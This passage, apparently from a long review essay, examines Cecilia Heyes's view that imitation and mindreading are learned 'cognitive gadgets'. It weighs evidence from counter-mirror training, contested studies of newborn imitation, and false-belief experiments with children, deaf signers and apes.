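| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

After ten pairings the strength is 0.89, and further practice adds little. If the baby then sees a smile without smiling herself, the surprise is negative and the link weakens.

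Besides being paired with the movement, the sight has to predict it better than the rest of the situation does, which psychologists call contingency. Suppose a baby smiles in 80 per cent of the moments when she can see a smile and in 20 per cent of the moments when she can't, while her mother and the familiar room are there throughout. If she learns equally fast from smiling and from not smiling, the link between these background cues and smiling settles at a strength of about 0.2, and the link between the sight of a smile and smiling at about 0.6. If she smiles 80 per cent of the time whether or not she can see a smile, the background ends up with 0.8 and the sight of a smile with nothing, even though she has seen just as many smiles while smiling. This is why babies don't link their movements to whatever happens to be in view, such as a ceiling lamp that is there whether or not they are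 kicking.

The rule fits less neatly when an adult copies a baby. It describes how a cue comes to predict what follows, but here the baby moves before seeing the adult's movement. Heyes adds to the basic rule by describing the links as working in both directions. The baby may also still be smiling when the adult smiles back.

### Copying a sequence for the first time

Links between single sights and movements explain how someone copies an action they can already do, but don't yet explain how a person learns a new one by watching. *Social learning through associative processes* presents a computer model in which a link between a situation and a response can change only when the learner performs the response. An animal in this model can't learn a new skill by observation alone, though watching can speed up its later practice.

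Heyes's solution connects two abilities that people already have. They can learn the order of things they see, such as a series of coloured lights, and they can learn the order of their own movements through practice, as when learning to ride a bike. Suppose a dance teacher turns, claps and stamps. A pupil who has done each of these before, but never in this order, learns the order by watching. Seeing each movement also activates her own matching movement through an existing link, so her movements are activated in the same order and begin to form a chain. She can then try the sequence without having practised it.

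On this account, a person can copy a new arrangement of familiar elements but has trouble with an element for which they have no link. Experiments on pressing keys show limits of this kind. Heyes reports that people who had watched someone press a complicated sequence of keys could reproduce it if their fingers were in the same positions on the keyboard as the model's, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs instead of their fingers. If they had learned the order of the keys in a more abstract form, they should have been able to reproduce it with any part of the hand. These limits fit better with the idea that people learn matches for particular parts of the body.

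### Retraining adults

If experience creates the links, different experience should be able to change them. Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes tested this in 2007 with counter-mirror training. They made participants' hand muscles twitch by applying a magnetic pulse over the part of the brain that controls the hand. A muscle twitches more if the brain is already preparing to use it. Before training, participants' index fingers twitched more when they saw an index finger move than when they saw a little finger move, and the reverse was true of their little fingers. One group then practised moving the little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. Afterwards, the pattern had reversed, so their little fingers twitched more when they saw an index finger move.

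Andrea Cavallo and colleagues (2014) found that the trained and natural responses were both present from about 200 milliseconds after the observed movement began. If participants had kept the original matching system and merely added a rule on top of it, the trained response should have appeared later than the natural one. The result therefore favours the view that training changes the links themselves, at least as far as can be measured with this method.

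Other experiments measure how hard it is not to imitate. Participants have to make a movement chosen in advance, such as opening a hand, as soon as they see a hand move on a screen. They are faster if the hand on the screen opens than if it closes, even though they know its movement is irrelevant. A robotic hand has a weaker effect than a human one. Clare Press and colleagues briefly trained people to make the same movements as a robot. Heyes reports that these people then imitated robots as much as they imitated other people.

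Richard Cook and colleagues (2010) used this method to test whether contingency matters. Their participants learned to respond to a hand movement with the opposite movement, which reduces automatic imitation. For some, the movement on the screen reliably predicted when they had to respond, while for others it predicted nothing, because they also had to respond when no hand had moved. The first group showed less automatic imitation afterwards, so they had learned more from the training. The result fits the Rescorla-Wagner rule better than a simpler theory in which links strengthen whenever two things happen together.

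All these participants were adults who had been imitating for decades, and even a genetically inherited system might be open to retraining. Heyes grants that the experiments are not proof, but argues that the associative account predicted their results, whereas supporters of an innate matching device have to explain why an hour or two of practice could reverse it. They could answer that the device is adjustable, but they would then need evidence of what it contributes beyond learning. The obvious place to look for that evidence is in babies who have had almost no time to learn.

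*What's Special about Human Imitation?* raises a different objection, based on apes raised among people. Apes that succeed at one kind of imitation do not necessarily succeed at others, which is surprising if the same general learning processes underlie all of them. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Heyes also holds that each match needs its own experience, so an ape with plenty of practice in one kind of task and little in another should have uneven abilities. The finding would count against Heyes's view if the apes had had equally good practice in both.

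### Do newborns imitate?

Babies can learn associations early. In *The Predictive Nature of Individual Differences in Early Associative Learning*, one-month-olds learned to blink at a tone that usually came just before a puff of air. But a baby a few days old has had very little chance to see a facial expression while making it. If newborns really copied a range of facial gestures, that would be strong evidence against the associative account.

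*Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest study of a single group of babies. The researchers recruited 106 babies and visited them at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. At each visit, an experimenter presented eleven displays. Nine were things a person might copy: sticking out the tongue, opening the mouth, a happy face, a sad face, pointing a finger, grasping, and three sounds ("mmm", "eee" and a click). In the other two, a spoon came out of a tube and a box opened, movements somewhat like those of a tongue and a mouth.

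This design let the researchers test whether babies stuck out their tongues more at an adult doing the same than at each of the ten other displays. None of the nine gestures was more common after the matching display than after every other display. Tongue protrusion came closest. In the 64 babies with enough data to follow over time, it was more common after the matching display than after seven of the others, but not significantly more common than after an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. Whether the babies appeared to imitate therefore depended on the control. With only mouth opening as the control, as in many earlier studies, the researchers would have found "imitation" at one week and at nine weeks, but with only the happy face they would have found none at any age.

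Meltzoff and twelve other researchers replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, which lists eleven flaws in the study. For example, a session of eleven displays could tire a newborn, some of the babies were drowsy, and babies of this age can't make an "eee" sound. The babies also saw each gesture for no more than 30 seconds. In an earlier review of 23 studies, every study that showed a gesture for at least 60 seconds found imitation, compared with 31 per cent of those that showed it for 40 seconds or less.

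Meltzoff and colleagues also re-analysed the data, comparing tongue protrusion after the matching display with the average across all ten controls rather than with each control separately. They found significantly more of it after the matching display at all four ages. The effects were fairly small, between 0.24 and 0.40 standard deviations. They noted that 39 of the 40 separate comparisons went in the direction expected from imitation, and argued that it is unreasonable to require all 40 to be significant.

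They are right about that requirement, because a study of this size will miss some real differences by chance. But their own test compares the tongue display with the average of ten controls, which include a tube, a box and two hand movements. A baby who pokes out its tongue at any interesting silent face would do so more for the tongue display than for this average, even if it was not imitating. The three silent faces are therefore the most informative controls, and they are the ones that did not differ significantly from the tongue display over the study as a whole. In *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020), Oostenbroek's group call the re-analysis "statistically liberal" and object that it was chosen after the event.

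Even if the re-analysis is correct, it supports the imitation of only one gesture, sticking out the tongue. A baby could have a reflex for that gesture without any general way of matching sights to movements. Babies may also stick out their tongues for reasons other than imitation. Michon and colleagues cite experiments in which four-week-olds did it as often at flashing lights or music as at an adult doing it. Fetuses make similar mouth movements at about 28 weeks of gestation, when they have nobody to copy, and the movements fade around three months after birth. Some researchers think these movements are part of the development of breathing and swallowing.

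Other studies have reported imitation in newborns. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) examined footage of 42 babies in their first three days of life, frame by frame, and reported that they imitated finger gestures and head tilts as well as tongue protrusion. These babies were younger than those in the longitudinal study, who were eleven days old on average at their first session. If the result holds up, it is much harder to explain as a mouth reflex.

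In *Does neonatal imitation exist?* (2021), Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the longitudinal study, combined 336 results from 33 groups of babies up to six weeks old. On average, babies made a gesture more often after seeing it than in the control condition, by 0.68 standard deviations, which is quite large. But the results varied widely from study to study. None of thirteen features of method that reviewers had suggested, including how long the babies saw each gesture, explained the variation, but which research group ran the study did. Six of the sixteen research groups consistently found imitation, and the rest did not.

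The least precise studies also tended to report the largest effects, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Davis and colleagues leave open whether the successful laboratories may have had too much freedom in how they collected and analysed their data, or may do something important that nobody has recorded. Over half of the studies, for example, did not report whether the babies had already seen the experimenter's face, a detail Meltzoff considers important. Either way, the average of 0.68 is not a reliable estimate, because it depends heavily on which laboratories did the work.

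Newer evidence has not resolved the matter. In *Neonatal mimicry of caregivers at home*, parents made the faces while a webcam filmed the baby. Data from 17 babies gave moderate evidence against imitation of tongue protrusion and were inconclusive about mouth opening. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeat infant experiments together, has planned a much larger study with standard methods, which a paper on infant mimicry still described as upcoming in May 2026. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that some of the findings the network has re-tested held up well and others did not. Its record therefore gives no strong reason to expect either outcome.

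Current evidence that newborns have a general ability to imitate is too weak to support the claim of an innate matching device. This does not show that imitation is learned, because such a device could mature after birth, as teeth do. The associative account still needs separate evidence that the right experience produces imitation.

### Babies whom adults imitate

Essler, Becher and colleagues observed the same mothers and babies at play several times for *Longitudinal evidence that infants develop their imitation abilities by being imitated* (2023). The babies were six months old at the first visit and eighteen months at the last, according to The Sector's *New study shows that imitation is a core aspect of infant skill*. Children whose mothers had imitated them more tended to become better imitators. Earlier studies found a similar pattern for faces. Four-month-olds mimicked facial expressions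 more if their mothers tended to copy theirs, and babies whose mothers had imitated them more at two months showed more activity in movement areas of the brain when they watched facial expressions at nine months.

Babies also respond when someone imitates them, well before they are skilled imitators. Sauciuc, Zlakowska and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants*, had an experimenter either copy everything a baby did or respond just as promptly with a different action. The 16 six-month-olds looked and smiled more when the experimenter copied them. They also repeated or varied their actions more, as if to test whether the adult would follow. To tell the two conditions apart, they must already have had some way of matching their own actions with the ones they saw.

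These studies can't show that being imitated causes the difference. Mothers who copy their babies may be more responsive in other ways, and shared genes could again explain the results. Randomly assigning babies to different experiences avoids both problems.

Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026) did this with four-month-olds in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*. They gave each family a toy book containing a small mirror, but used Velcro to restrict access to the mirror for half of the babies. They asked parents to put the baby in front of the book for about 20 minutes a day for two weeks. Parents reported that babies with unrestricted access looked at their reflection for about 18 minutes a day and the others for about 7. The second group's time wasn't zero because babies also see themselves in other places.

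Before and after the two weeks, the babies watched videos of other babies moving their mouths or eyebrows. Electrodes on the cheek and brow picked up tiny muscle movements, which would show whether a baby was mimicking the face on the screen. Sensors on the scalp measured a brain rhythm that weakens when the areas controlling movement become active. The researchers had registered in advance their predictions that the mirror would increase both mimicry and brain activity.

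The training did not increase mimicry in the 76 babies with usable muscle recordings. The two groups did not differ, and babies who spent more time at the mirror did not change more. Neither group showed reliable mimicry before or after the training. The brain recordings, from 52 babies, did show a difference. After two weeks, the mirror group had more activity over the area on the right side of the brain that controls the face, but not over the visual areas at the back of the head.

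However, 34 of those 52 babies had no usable brain recording from before the training. As planned, the researchers filled each gap with the average for the baby's group, so only 18 babies had a real measurement both before and after. The test of whether the groups had changed differently across the brain areas also fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.052). The researchers therefore added an analysis of the later recordings alone, which they had not registered, and it showed a clear difference between the groups over the right-hand face area (*p* = 0.002). This analysis avoids the filled-in baselines but can't measure change, so it relies on random assignment having made the groups similar at the start. In the muscle recordings, only 19 of the 76 babies lacked a usable first measurement.

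Richmond and colleagues suggest that the babies may have linked moving their faces in general with seeing a face, because they rarely smiled or frowned while looking in the mirror. That would explain why brain activity increased but mimicry did not. It would also mean that the brain result is not evidence of the specific matches the associative account depends on. The lack of mimicry is also hard to interpret. Earlier experiments had found mimicry at this age, but they showed each expression three times in a row, and a study in which no group mimics is unlikely to detect what increases mimicry. The experiment gives tentative support to the idea that experience changes how a baby's brain responds to faces. The prediction about behaviour failed, and the associative account still lacks a randomised experiment showing that such experience makes young babies mimic faces.

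### Learned, but from what?

Markus Paulus, one of the researchers on the study of mothers and babies, says in LMU Munich's *Origin of cultural learning* that the ability to imitate is "itself a product of cultural learning". This goes further than the evidence, because people could learn to imitate even if cultural selection did not give the ability its useful design.

A child can learn individually to match hand movements by watching her own hands. A simulated agent has also learned to imitate through reinforcement. The child needs other people or mirrors to learn to match facial movements, but this shows only that the learning is social, not that it is cultural. Adults may copy her because they have an inherited liking for babies' faces, in which case genes would supply the experience that builds the links between seeing a movement and making it.

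The case that culture shapes imitation is stronger if communities give children different experience and the children's imitation differs accordingly. Viktoriya Wörmann and colleagues (2012) compared 20 mothers and babies in the German city of Münster, where face-to-face play is common, with 24 from Nso farming families in Cameroon, where it is less common. At six weeks, mothers and babies in both groups rarely smiled at each other or copied each other's smiles, and the rates were similar. By twelve weeks, both the mothers and the babies in Münster did so more often than their Nso counterparts. The difference appeared as the babies gained experience, which fits the associative account, although the Münster babies may have had more occasions to imitate rather than a greater ability.

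Even a clear difference in ability would not be enough to show cultural selection. On the associative account, a link is accurate because the baby's experience paired a movement with the sight of the same movement, not because people tried many faulty versions of the link and kept the best. Selection could have shaped the practices that provide the pairings, such as face-to-face games, dances and drills, and through them the range of actions that people in a community can copy. But this would require some of these practices to have spread because they made people better imitators. Heyes suggests that groups with a wider range would cooperate and hunt better, but she illustrates this with an imaginary population.

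## Mindreading

Mindreading is working out what other people think and want. A neighbour does it when he sees a woman pat her coat pocket, stop and turn back towards her house, and concludes that she wants her keys and thinks she left them indoors. Beliefs can't be seen, so it is harder to explain how a child could learn to mindread than how a child could learn to copy a wave. Heyes thinks children learn it from people who can already do it, mostly through conversation.

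### The false-belief task

Much of the evidence comes from versions of a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) describes one about a mouse called Sam, whose home has two exits, A and B, with a box in front of each. Sam believes his cheese is in box A, but the child watching the story knows it is now in box B. When Sam is about to fetch his cheese, the experimenter asks where he will come out.

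The right answer is exit A, because Sam will go where he thinks the cheese is. A child who answers B has reported where the cheese really is. Sam has to be wrong for the test to work, because otherwise the child could predict his movements from her own knowledge without considering what he thinks.

Children begin to answer such questions correctly at about four. In the experiment with Sam, most of the young three-year-olds said he would come out at exit B, but they looked towards exit A just before he was due to appear. Either these children understood more than they could say, or their gaze and their answers depended on different mental processes.

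### Four explanations

On the first of four accounts, children inherit a mechanism for representing beliefs. Three-year-olds fail the task because they can't yet hold back their own knowledge of where the cheese is, or because they misunderstand why the adult is asking. As they develop, they become able to use and express an understanding they already had.

Simulation theorists think that children understand other minds by starting from their own. A girl imagines being in Sam's place, sets aside what she alone has seen, and notices what she would then believe and do. She improves as she gets better at observing her own thoughts and ignoring what Sam doesn't know.

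According to "theory-theory", children work more like scientists. A girl might start with the hypothesis that people look for an object where it actually is. After seeing her father search the wrong drawer for his glasses, she revises it, and eventually explains such mistakes by supposing that people act on beliefs, which can be false.

Heyes's own explanation is that children learn mindreading through instruction. Adults teach them which mental states there are and how these lead to action by saying things like "he thinks it's in there, but he's wrong", telling stories about misunderstandings and talking over past quarrels. Heyes suggests that in Western societies, parents and other adults lay the foundations in early childhood, and friends and fiction become more important later.

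These explanations can be combined. A child might need an inherited ability to imagine other situations before she could understand what adults tell her about beliefs. Their proponents disagree about where the useful design of the mature ability comes from.

### Minds and print

Heyes and Frith (2014), in *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, compare learning to read minds with learning to read print. Both involve getting from signs to meanings, using specialised brain areas. Autism can impair mindreading, and dyslexia can impair reading; both disorders are heritable. Both abilities also vary between cultures around a common core. For example, children in China and Iran tend to understand how people come to know things before they understand that people's beliefs can differ, while children in Australia and the United States usually show the opposite order. Heyes and Frith also argue that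 explicit mindreading, the kind people can put into words, takes a long time to learn and depends on teaching.

Strickland and Jacob give the most detailed criticism in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*. They point out that many societies have lacked writing, but nobody has found a population of healthy adults who can't ascribe beliefs, intentions and desires. Children need years of deliberate lessons to read, whereas adults rarely set out to teach them about beliefs. Reading also reuses brain circuits that already recognised objects and faces, but Strickland and Jacob see no comparable evidence that the circuits for mindreading once did something else.

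In her reply, Heyes says she drew the parallels only to weaken the case for an instinct, and that the case for a cultural origin has to come from studies of how children learn. She doubts that either genes or culture could build a complex mechanism without adapting existing parts, so knowing which parts mindreading reuses would not show which of the two produced it. She does not claim that adults see themselves as teachers, only that they instruct children in the course of ordinary talk. This is a fair defence, but it makes the analogy with reading much weaker, because deliberate lessons are a large part of why the origin of reading is so clear.

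Dan Sperber, a cognitive scientist who joined the discussion, raised a deeper problem with the idea that children learn mindreading as they learn to read. A child learning to read uses an ability she already has, sorting shapes into categories. To understand that Leila believes the cat is on the mat, she has to represent another person's representation. Sperber says that teaching this to a child who lacks the capacity would be like teaching an animal that sees in black and white to see colours, and that he has never seen an account of how it could be done.

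One possible answer is that children learn to represent other people's beliefs by learning grammar. "Sam thinks that the cheese is in box A" can be true even if the cheese is elsewhere, so a child who learns how such sentences work might acquire a way to keep Sam's belief separate from her own. Sperber could reply that the child won't know what "thinks" refers to unless she already has some idea of belief. The proposal therefore needs evidence that practice with such sentences helps children who fail the false-belief task.

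*How is mindreading really like reading*, a 2019 commentary on Heyes's book, points out that mindreaders, unlike readers, have no visible code to decipher. It argues that the two skills are alike because both require picking out which inferences are relevant. A man who opens a fridge may be hungry, may be checking for milk, or may have forgotten what he came for, and his movements don't show which. On this view, culture may contribute mainly an apprenticeship in thinking as other mindreaders do.

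### Evidence that conversation matters

A natural experiment began in Nicaragua in the late 1970s, when schools started bringing deaf children together and the children began to create a new sign language. The first group to learn it had very few signs for mental states. A second group, about ten years younger, learned the language when it had more of these signs, including "know" and "think".

In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested members of both groups with a task that needed little language. As Scientific American describes it, participants saw pictures of two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy left, and the other moved the toy. Participants then chose a final picture, of the first boy returning and looking either under the bed or in the new place. The younger signers were more likely to choose the bed, the correct answer. Pyers and Senghas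 followed the signers for two years, and those whose language developed also got better at the task.

The older signers had had ten more years to observe their own thoughts and other people's behavior. If either kind of observation were enough, they should have done better than the younger group, so the result counts against simulation and theory-building as complete explanations. But there were fewer than twenty signers in all, and they weren't assigned to groups at random. The result also doesn't fit neatly with instruction by experts, because the younger signers can't have learned all their mental-state signs from the older ones, who hardly used them. They may have developed some of these signs among themselves, which would make conversation between peers as important as teaching by experts.

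The effect also seems specific. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports on deaf adults who had lived for at least 25 years with little or no exposure to a language and communicated with gestures of their own. These adults could work out what someone else sees, and they passed tests of "representational change", which usually ask people to recall a belief of their own that turned out to be wrong. They had only limited success with other people's false beliefs. A general difficulty with tests does not explain this pattern. However, if the adults really understood their own past mistakes, some grasp of belief can develop with very little language.

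It isn't clear whether the Nicaraguan signers lacked the idea of false belief or only the ability to reason with it deliberately. The Transmitter notes that nobody had tested whether the signers would look towards the right place, as the three-year-olds did with Sam.

Claire Hughes and colleagues (2005) gave a set of mindreading tasks to 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins in Britain. The scores of identical twins correlated at 0.53, and so did those of fraternal twins. By the simple formula used for reading, heritability is 2 × (0.53 − 0.53), or zero. Growing up in the same family accounts for about 53 per cent of the variation, and the rest comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

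This is good evidence that the differences between these five-year-olds came mostly from their surroundings. It does not show that mindreading has no genetic basis, because genes would contribute nothing to the differences if every child inherited the same mechanism. An earlier study of 119 pairs of three-year-old twins found a substantial genetic influence, so the answer may depend on age or on the tests. As Heyes acknowledges, the twin data also do not show what kind of learning mattered. Families could affect how much children talk about minds, but they also affect vocabulary and many other things.

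Training studies can show more directly what makes a difference. Heidi Lohmann and Michael Tomasello (2003) worked with 138 three-year-olds, using objects that looked like one thing and turned out to be another. They compared four kinds of training, each lasting three sessions:

| Training | Misleading objects | Language | Better at false-belief tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | Yes | No discussion of the objects | No |
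| Conversation | Yes | Talk that shifted between views of the object, without mental-state words | Yes |
| Grammar | No | Sentences of the form "she thinks that…" | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Shifting views and "thinks that" sentences | Yes, with the largest gains |

Over three sessions, showing children that appearances can mislead was not enough to improve their understanding of beliefs, but talking with them was. The success of the grammar training supports the idea that the kind of sentences it used helps children represent beliefs. Yet children also improved without hearing any mental-state words, so adults need not name beliefs to help a child understand them. However, the children were close to the age at which most children pass the test, so the training may have helped them use an understanding they already had.

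In many Pacific societies, adults talk less about minds, and people hold that it is impossible, or at least very hard, to know what someone else thinks or feels. Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble (2013) gave a false-belief task to more than 300 children in Samoa. Most didn't pass until about age eight, around four years later than children in Europe and North America.

A mechanism that matured on a fixed schedule would not produce such a large difference by itself. But children who have learned not to speculate about other people's thoughts may be reluctant to answer, even if they understand. Chris Frith reports a similar problem in Japan, where children pass the usual spoken tasks later than Western children. The delay disappeared when they could point to where the character would go. Some of the gap in Samoa may therefore come from how children talk about behaviour.

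All four lines of evidence suggest that language and conversation affect explicit mindreading. Language models trained on text can solve many written false-belief problems, so text must contain a lot of usable information about beliefs. None of these studies shows that cultural selection shaped the ability, because none traces how competing ways of mindreading spread. *Explaining Human Mind-Reading* argues that mindreading varies too much between cultures and is too inaccurate to be simply an inherited response to social life, but that a purely cultural account predicts more variation and less accuracy than is found.

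### Infants and apes

Infants appear to track beliefs long before anyone could have explained beliefs to them. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed 15-month-olds an actor who put a toy in one of two boxes. In some versions, the toy moved to the other box while she wasn't watching. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* reports that the infants then looked for less time when the actor searched where she had left the toy than when she searched where it really was. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so these infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief.

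Victoria Southgate and colleagues (2007) found similar results by watching where 25-month-olds looked before someone acted. They showed the children a film of a woman behind a screen with two small doors. She watched a puppet put an object in a box by one of the doors. When a phone call distracted her, the puppet moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The doors then lit up, which the children had learned meant she was about to reach through one. Of the 20 children in the final sample, 17 looked first at the door where she should have expected to find the object.

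Christopher Krupenye and colleagues reported in 2016 that great apes also look in anticipation towards the place where a person falsely believes something is. The continuity interpretation, as Heyes calls it, is that infants, apes and adults all use the same specialised mechanism. If this is right, mindreading can't be a gadget, because it develops in infants before conversation about the mind and in apes without any such conversation.

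Two other interpretations are compatible with Heyes's theory. On the two-systems view, which Frith prefers, people have a fast, inflexible system that tracks belief-like states and later acquire a slower, explicit one. Only the explicit system depends on culture. Heyes prefers "submentalising", the view that infants and apes respond to colours, shapes and movements using general attention and memory, without representing mental states.

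One proposal of this kind is that infants take more interest in what another person is attending to, and so remember it better. In Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment, infants would remember the toy best in the place where the actor last saw it. A search in the other box would then match their memory poorly, even if they had no idea what she believed.

*Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (2025) gives some evidence that another person's attention affects what infants remember. The researchers showed infants an object that changed its hiding place while an agent either watched or missed the move. When the object reappeared, they measured the infants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Nine-month-olds seemed to expect the object where the agent falsely believed it was, although they had seen it move. Eighteen-month-olds remembered its true location. The younger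 infants' mistakes were not associated with correct predictions of what the agent would do, so they apparently adopted her view of the world without using it to predict her behaviour.

Other results are harder to explain on the submentalising view. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues gave apes experience with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. For some apes it was opaque, while others could see through it up close. All of them then watched a film in which an actor stood behind such a barrier as an object moved. The apes that had found the barrier opaque were more likely to expect the actor to search where the object had been. Since both groups saw the same film, its colours and movements can't explain the difference. The apes must have applied what they had learned about the barrier, but they might have used a rule about how people behave after something blocks their view, without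 any concept of belief.

Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2023) suggest that children come to understand other people's mistaken views in two steps. Toddlers can respond appropriately to a mistaken person while playing or communicating with them. At preschool age, children learn to stand back and judge how the person's view differs from the facts. This would explain why toddlers help a mistaken adult sensibly but can't answer questions about Sam.

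Heyes cites two findings against continuity. Giving adults a second task at the same time interferes with their explicit mindreading but not their implicit mindreading. Some autistic adults pass explicit tests but don't look in anticipation towards where someone with a false belief will go. These differences would be hard to explain if a single mechanism produced both kinds of mindreading. But the autism finding comes from the same looking test that Southgate and colleagues used with toddlers, so it is only as trustworthy as that test.

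### Repeating the tests

Schuwerk and colleagues tried to repeat Southgate's result with 48 two- and three-year-olds. They excluded 28, nearly all for not correctly anticipating the woman's reach in practice trials where she knew where the object was. Only 7 of the remaining 20 looked first at the correct door. A second attempt with 78 children aged 25 months also failed, though a similar one with 115 adults succeeded.

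Some of the original researchers then joined a larger replication attempt. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Karman and colleagues (2021) tested 160 children of the same age and found no sign that the children predicted actions from beliefs. In the last practice trial, only 54 per cent of the children they could include looked at the correct door, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If children don't predict what the woman will do even when she knows where the object is, the test can't show whether they understand when she is mistaken.

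Other kinds of tests have done somewhat better. *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, by Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, describes a test in which an experimenter left a toy tiger in a box and went out. A colleague moved the tiger to a second box and locked both. The experimenter then came back and tugged at the first box. Of 94 infants aged about 18 months, 59 went to the box that now held the tiger rather than the one she was trying to open.

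The infants may have realised that she thought the tiger was still in the first box, or only that she wanted it and didn't know where it was. Some might have gone to the tiger whatever she knew, and Powell and colleagues did not test what infants did when she had seen it move. They did replicate an earlier finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to other people's ignorance, but two experiments like Onishi and Baillargeon's failed. When the actor was mistaken, the infants' looking times did not indicate that they expected her to search in either place. Infants may notice whether someone knows about a change before they can represent what that person wrongly believes.

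ManyBabies 2, a project in the network of infant laboratories that also plans to re-test newborn imitation, began with this simpler distinction. Its members include researchers who had found belief tracking in infants and others who had looked for it without finding it. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months, tested in 47 laboratories.

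*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants watch a cartoon of a bear chasing a mouse. The mouse runs through a forked tunnel, comes out on one side and hides in a box there. The bear follows and is out of sight in the tunnel for four seconds, during which the researchers record which exit the participant looks at. After four practice films, participants see the mouse hide in one box and then move to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear sees the move. In the ignorance condition, the bear sees the mouse enter the tunnel but nothing after that.

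A viewer who keeps track of what the bear knows should look more at the mouse's side in the knowledge condition. The researchers' statistical model gives these averages for the share of looking time, out of the time spent on the two exits, that went to the exit near the mouse:

| | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults distinguished knowledge from ignorance. They even tended to expect an ignorant bear to go the wrong way, although it had seen neither hiding place and had no reason to prefer either side. This shows that they took account of what the bear had seen, but not that they thought it had a false belief.

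The toddlers looked at the mouse's side more when the bear was ignorant, which was not the difference anyone had predicted. The data were about 21 times more probable if the two conditions differed than if they did not. The direction of the toddlers' first look gave much weaker evidence of any difference.

Toddlers may be able to tell knowledge from ignorance even though they failed to make the distinction here. In the practice films they anticipated where the bear would go, so they could follow a simple chase. The test films were harder to follow. In the knowledge condition, the bear left briefly and came back before the mouse changed boxes, and viewers had to watch both animals to work out what the bear had seen. Adults glanced between the two more often in this condition than in the other. Toddlers mostly followed the mouse and may have missed that the bear was watching.

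The conditions also differed in timing, and the toddlers may have got bored in the knowledge condition because it was more like the practice films. They might also have expected the mouse to help an ignorant bear by revealing where it was. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues offer these only as possibilities to test. They had not made the films as simple as possible because they planned to compare them with later films about false beliefs. A toddler who fails this test might still pass a simpler one in which the bear stays put and wears a blindfold.

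The replication record therefore weakens the strongest objection to the gadget view but doesn't remove it. Heyes no longer has to explain away consistent evidence that two-year-olds look where a mistaken person will search. But some experiments still suggest that infants and apes are sensitive to what others have seen, and poor tests can't show that they aren't.

### Can children learn from people before they can read minds?

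Mindreading is a learning strategy because it helps people to learn almost anything from one another. For example, a pupil who calculates 41 − 23 as 22 may think that you always take the smaller digit from the larger. A teacher who recognises this belief can correct it, and so prevent the same error in other subtractions, whereas a teacher who only marks the answer wrong leaves the pupil to find the mistake herself. Heyes considers mindreading the most likely "special ingredient" of human teaching.

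Learners also use mindreading to judge whom to believe. Shiri Einav and Elizabeth Robinson (2011) showed children two informants who both named animals correctly, one unaided and the other only with help. Four- and five-year-olds preferred to learn new names from the unaided informant, but three-year-olds showed no preference. The older children were judging what the informants knew, not just how often they were right. Children make simpler distinctions earlier. In an experiment Zimmer reports, 27-month-olds already favoured "know", which signals certainty, over "think".

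Strickland and Jacob object that children could not learn mindreading from others if they already needed it to learn anything from others. The objection rests on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication. Suppose a father points at an icy step and says "careful". On Grice's account, he intends his daughter to notice the ice, partly by recognising that he wants her to. She has to work out both that he wants her to notice the ice and that he wants her to recognise this. If all language and teaching worked like this, a child would have to be a skilled mindreader before anyone could tell her anything about minds.

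Heyes has two replies. The first is that Grice was reconstructing what makes communication rational, which need not describe what goes on in a speaker's or listener's head. The second draws on the philosopher Richard Moore, who argues that this kind of communication can begin with much less understanding of other minds. A child needs a basic grasp of what people want and are trying to do, and has to keep some track of what they have and haven't seen. The girl on the step can follow her father's finger, see the ice and connect his tone with earlier falls. Many such exchanges teach her words, which he can later use to explain that her brother slipped because he thought the step was dry.

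The reply answers the charge of circularity, because what children need at the start is much simpler than what conversation later teaches them. It also narrows Heyes's claim. She describes the starting point as knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes, but many psychologists would say that understanding what people want and see is already mindreading. On their definition, children would need some mindreading that nobody had taught them, and conversation would add the ability to reason about beliefs.

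## Rules for whom to copy and how to memorise and solve problems

Some learning strategies are simple enough to put into words, such as "copy the boat builder with the largest fleet" or "repeat the list under your breath". People can tell each other these rules, so they should be the easiest strategies to learn from a culture. However, people may act as if they were following a rule they have never heard, and some rules are easy to work out alone.

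### Bats, planets and cooks

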